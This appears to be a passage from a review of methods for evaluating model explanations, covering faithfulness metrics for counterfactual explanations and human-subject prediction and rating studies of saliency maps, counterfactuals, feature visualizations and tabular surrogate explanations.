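Average distance can favour a point where the class has no members. If the members of a class form a ring with a radius of 1, the empty centre is on average 1.00 away from them, while a point on the ring is on average 1.27 away. Measuring distance to only the nearest few samples would avoid this, but one stray sample could then make a bad counterfactual score well. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that someone must choose a suitable distance for each kind of data.

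### A search that optimises its own score

ECCCo's lead on unfaithfulness comes partly from how unfaithfulness is measured, because ECCCo lowers the energy and the sampler also moves towards inputs with low energy. PPCEF had the same advantage on the density it optimises.

An earlier variant, ECCCo-L1, uses the unfaithfulness score itself as a penalty. On California Housing with a simple network, ECCCo-L1 scored 1.22 with the penalty and 1.25 without it, according to the appendix of Altmeyer and colleagues, so the penalty reduced unfaithfulness by only 0.03. ECCCo scored 3.81, but its results were probably on a different scale. With the penalty switched off in ECCCo-L1 and the energy term switched off in ECCCo, the two should be the same method. They match on every other measure, yet ECCCo's unfaithfulness is 3.98 rather than 1.25.

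ECCCo's varying plausibility across models is better evidence than its unfaithfulness scores, since its objective contains no real data from the requested class.

### Models without gradients or classes

Langevin steps need gradients, so evaluators can't use the published score for random forests or other models built from decision trees. Altmeyer and colleagues note that ECCCo's penalties could work with a gradient-free search. A sampler that proposes random moves and accepts them according to their energy would also avoid gradients, although it could be slow with many features. But a random forest that outputs only class probabilities has no separate logits, so the evaluator would have to invent them. The obvious choice is the logarithm of each probability, which turns the energy into the probability-based guidance function above.

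A regression model's output has a fixed value and unit, so shifting it changes the prediction, but there is no class logit to read as an energy. An evaluator could instead use the squared distance from a requested value as guidance. If the requested strength for the Concrete dataset is 56 megapascals, many mixes may have that predicted strength, including some that no builder could pour, and the guidance would be zero for all of them. The model's output alone can't rank these mixes, so a faithfulness score for regression would again need a separate, stated assumption about which inputs are realistic.

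## Experiments with people

Researchers test explanations on people in two main ways. In a rating study, participants rate how clear, plausible or satisfying they find an explanation. In a prediction study, they use the explanation to predict the model's behavior, and the researchers check their answers against the model. The task can be forward simulation, which means predicting the output for a given input, or counterfactual simulation, which means finding a change to the input that would alter the output.

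Ratings measure how plausible people find an explanation. They are not evidence of faithfulness, because raters usually know nothing about the model except what they learn from the explanation. If the bank told the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, she would probably find that convincing, even though the invented credit model has no income feature.

Prediction studies are more closely connected to faithfulness because the correct answer is whatever the model outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes them as testing a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor is a person or a language model. But people can also predict well from general knowledge, so a study needs a control group that sees no explanation. Poor predictions can also occur when an explanation is faithful but people don't know how to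 use it.

### Explanations with a known amount of error

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used both designs on the same 200 people. Participants saw curves with a highlighted region and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each curve in class A or class B. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. For some participants, the highlighting covered exactly that stretch. For others, Baer and colleagues shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on that stretch. Everyone had 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without it.

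With fully correct highlighting, participants predicted 69.0% of the test cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy was 62.5% when the highlighting was 85% correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. In the ratings, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked when the highlighting was fully correct. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although that group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct (0.28 to 0.43).

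Baer and colleagues suggest that further errors make no difference below some threshold of correctness, because accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55% correctness. However, accuracy at 70% correctness was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

People can predict a model's outputs correctly without understanding the model. In one study, 23 of the 51 people with fully correct highlighting got at least 80% of the test cases right, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The study used artificial curves and no trained model, so its percentages don't apply to tables or photographs.

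### Ratings of counterfactuals and automated metrics

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual metrics for counterfactuals agree with people's ratings. They trained XGBoost on three tabular datasets, covering edible and poisonous mushrooms, seven levels of obesity, and heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with CEGP, one of the methods in the CEL benchmark. CEGP found a valid counterfactual for fewer than half of the test cases in each dataset. From the valid counterfactuals, the researchers chose 85 with varied metric scores.

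After excluding one person who failed the attention checks, they had 167 participants, who each rated 12 counterfactuals. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The five questions asked whether:

- the model's predicted class was accurate;
- the explanation was understandable;
- it was plausible;
- it had enough detail;
- it was satisfying.

Three of the seven metrics were sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data. The other four were:

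- diversity, here meaning how unrelated the changed features are to each other;
- the oracle score, which multiplies the probabilities that XGBoost and a random forest give to the requested class;
- the trust score, which is high when the counterfactual is much nearer to training examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class;
- completeness, the share of the top five features' SHAP importance that belongs to the changed features.

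Participants hardly distinguished between the five questions. A single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers, so Liedeker and colleagues also averaged the answers into a combined score. The table shows the correlations they report between metrics and ratings.

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Metrics related to several ratings | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
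| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None | Weak, in both directions |
| All three (combined score only) | 85 | Trust score | 0.31 |

Across all 85 counterfactuals, every metric except the trust score had a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 with the combined score. The correlations were this weak partly because opposite results cancelled out, since diversity was negatively related to ratings for mushrooms and positively related to them for obesity. A metric can therefore match people's opinions fairly well on one dataset and be misleading on another.

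The direction of these relationships is uncertain. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But on their scale 1 means "Definitely Yes" and 4 means "Definitely No", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, a negative correlation with the number of changes means that people preferred more changes. The average ratings suggest that they didn't. Understandability averaged 1.87, the lowest of the five, which is favourable on the printed scale but would be poor on a reversed one. Reversing the scale would not change the strength of the correlations.

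#### Combining the metrics

Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics, using five types of model. They measured success on counterfactuals held out from training with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse. The average was −1.25 for linear regression, −1.87 for XGBoost, −0.89 for nearest neighbours and −0.47 for random forests, while the fifth type often failed to fit. In the example they present in detail, predicting satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, random forests averaged 0.07. The best combination had three metrics and reached 0.33, but this is probably partly due to luck, because it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals.

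These negative values are weaker evidence than they look. For heart disease, each model was fitted to only 20 counterfactuals at a time. Even if the seven metrics accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings, a linear regression fitted to 20 cases would be expected to score about −0.2 on new ones, assuming the metrics were normally distributed, because it would also fit the noise. The expected score would be positive only if the true share exceeded about 42%. With samples this small, we would also expect results to get worse as metrics are added, even if every metric contained some information.

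Other features of the study also make moderate relationships hard to find:

- With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the researchers calculate an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 or more. They would need about 89 per dataset to detect metrics that jointly explain 15% of the variation.
- Individual raters agreed little with each other, and even the averaged ratings had only modest reliability. If that reliability were 0.6, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.39.
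- All the counterfactuals came from one generator, and their combined scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale. Comparing good and bad generators might produce stronger correlations.

The study is good evidence that none of these metrics can replace ratings from lay people. It doesn't justify the paper's stronger claim of a structural mismatch between the metrics and people's perceptions. It also isn't evidence that the metrics fail to measure the properties they define, since a counterfactual can be close to the original input even if people rate it poorly.

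### Predicting what activates a unit

The best-known prediction experiments on image models test synthetic images made to activate one unit of a network strongly, an older method related to preferred samples. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images or real photographs that activated the unit. Lay people did as well as experts, and choosing units known for their clear synthetic images made no significant difference.

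The real photographs may have had an advantage as references in this test, because the two photographs participants chose between differed in many ways, including their subject. Participants could succeed by picking the one that looked more like the references. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, removed this shortcut by showing two copies of one photograph, each with a different square covered. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

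| Task | Synthetic references | Real photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different photographs, several references | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Two different photographs, one reference | 65% | 73% | Not reported |
| Two covered copies of one photograph | 68% | 66% to 67% | 60% |

On the harder task, real photographs no longer helped more than the other kind of reference, and both kinds raised people's scores by only six to eight percentage points over having no reference. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave a score of 63%. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

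Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks and 767 units. For every network, people did better with real photographs, answering about 80% correctly, than with synthetic images. For two networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones nearer the middle of the unit's range. Accuracy dropped sharply with real photographs and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. People therefore learn little about a unit's ordinary behaviour from seeing its strongest responses.

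Success on this task may also overstate what people have learned. The task shows them photographs that activate the unit weakly as well as strongly. In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), the weakly activating photographs rule out corn, so participants can reject the corn photograph without knowing what the unit detects. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating photographs with uninformative ones. People would score 50% on this version if the task measured only understanding of the unit.

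Newer synthetic images may be more useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 174 people in which images from a method called MACO led to better predictions on the covered-photograph task than images from the method used in the earlier studies. *VITAL* (2025) introduces another method and reports that 58 people judged how well its images matched a word or a set of real photographs. This is closer to a rating, since an image can match the word "goldfish" well without helping anyone predict the network.

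An evaluator could adapt the covered-photograph task to preferred samples. One group would see generated goldfish, another would see real photographs that the network labels "goldfish", and a third would see no images. All three groups would then be shown altered photographs, such as the grey and recoloured ones that Kıral and colleagues used, and predict which ones the network still recognises.

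### Predicting a tabular model

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran a large prediction study with tabular data. They trained neural networks to classify wines as low or high quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features for each. Participants saw an explanation of the network in the form of a list of feature weights, a small decision tree, or a mixture of the two. These explanations approximate the whole network, whereas SHAP and LIME explain one prediction at a time.

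The 340 participants each made 40 forward predictions, with feedback, and then tried 40 times to change the network's output by altering one feature. They saw the explanation in some trials but not in others.

| Task | Dataset | Weights | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Forward, explanation hidden | Wine | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Counterfactual | Wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

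The tree raised forward accuracy only while people could see it, by 15 points for mushrooms and 11 for wine. With weights, accuracy was about the same whether the weights were visible or hidden. Bin Rawshan and colleagues infer that weights are easier to remember. This is plausible for wine, since people who had learned the weights did better from memory than those who had learned the tree. For mushrooms, the weights may not have helped. The study has no group that never saw an explanation, and participants could also learn from the feedback.

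The tree's low counterfactual score on the wine data may be partly due to the tree itself, which only approximates the network. Participants who had the tree made smaller changes, probably just enough to cross the thresholds it showed. They could follow the tree correctly and still fall short of the network's boundary.

Another 300 people failed the initial comprehension questions and took no further part, so the results come only from those who passed, roughly half of those who tried.

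None of these experiments used a regression model. A forward test for regression could ask participants to estimate the model's output, such as the predicted strength of a concrete mix, and score them by the size of their error.

### Whether human judgement should be the final test

The argument for making people the final test is that explanations exist for people to use. In Baer and colleagues' study, more than half of the participants with perfect explanations got fewer than 80% of the test cases right, which no test of the model could have revealed. In the tabular study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose cases so that the weights and the tree each agreed with the network 90% of the time. Although the two explanations were equally good on that measure, people predicted the mushroom network much better with the tree.

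The same result shows why evaluators should keep the two kinds of test separate. The 13-point gap came from how people used the explanations, so someone who saw only the human scores could wrongly conclude that the weights were less faithful. Human scores also depend on the layout, the practice trials and what participants already know. Baer and colleagues note that earlier image studies found no clear link between correctness metrics and how well people performed, and suggest that participants often solved the tasks by recognising the pictures. Cost is another reason to separate the tests, since Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing every unit in one small network with people would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

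The weight that experiments with people deserve depends on the explanation's purpose. If doctors need an explanation to anticipate when a classifier will fail, the right final test is a study of how well they predict its failures. A heatmap that doesn't help them has failed, even if it is faithful to the model. For a lender's refusal notice, accuracy matters more than how useful applicants find it. In both cases, it makes sense to test the explanation against the model first. If it passes and people still predict badly, the evaluator has some reason to suspect the presentation.

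Researchers can use ratings to learn whether people find an explanation clear enough to read, but should not use them to judge which method is most faithful. Liedeker and colleagues plan to develop automated metrics that match human perception better. Such a metric would probably favour the REVISE image of a seven in Altmeyer and colleagues' example, regardless of what the network had learned.
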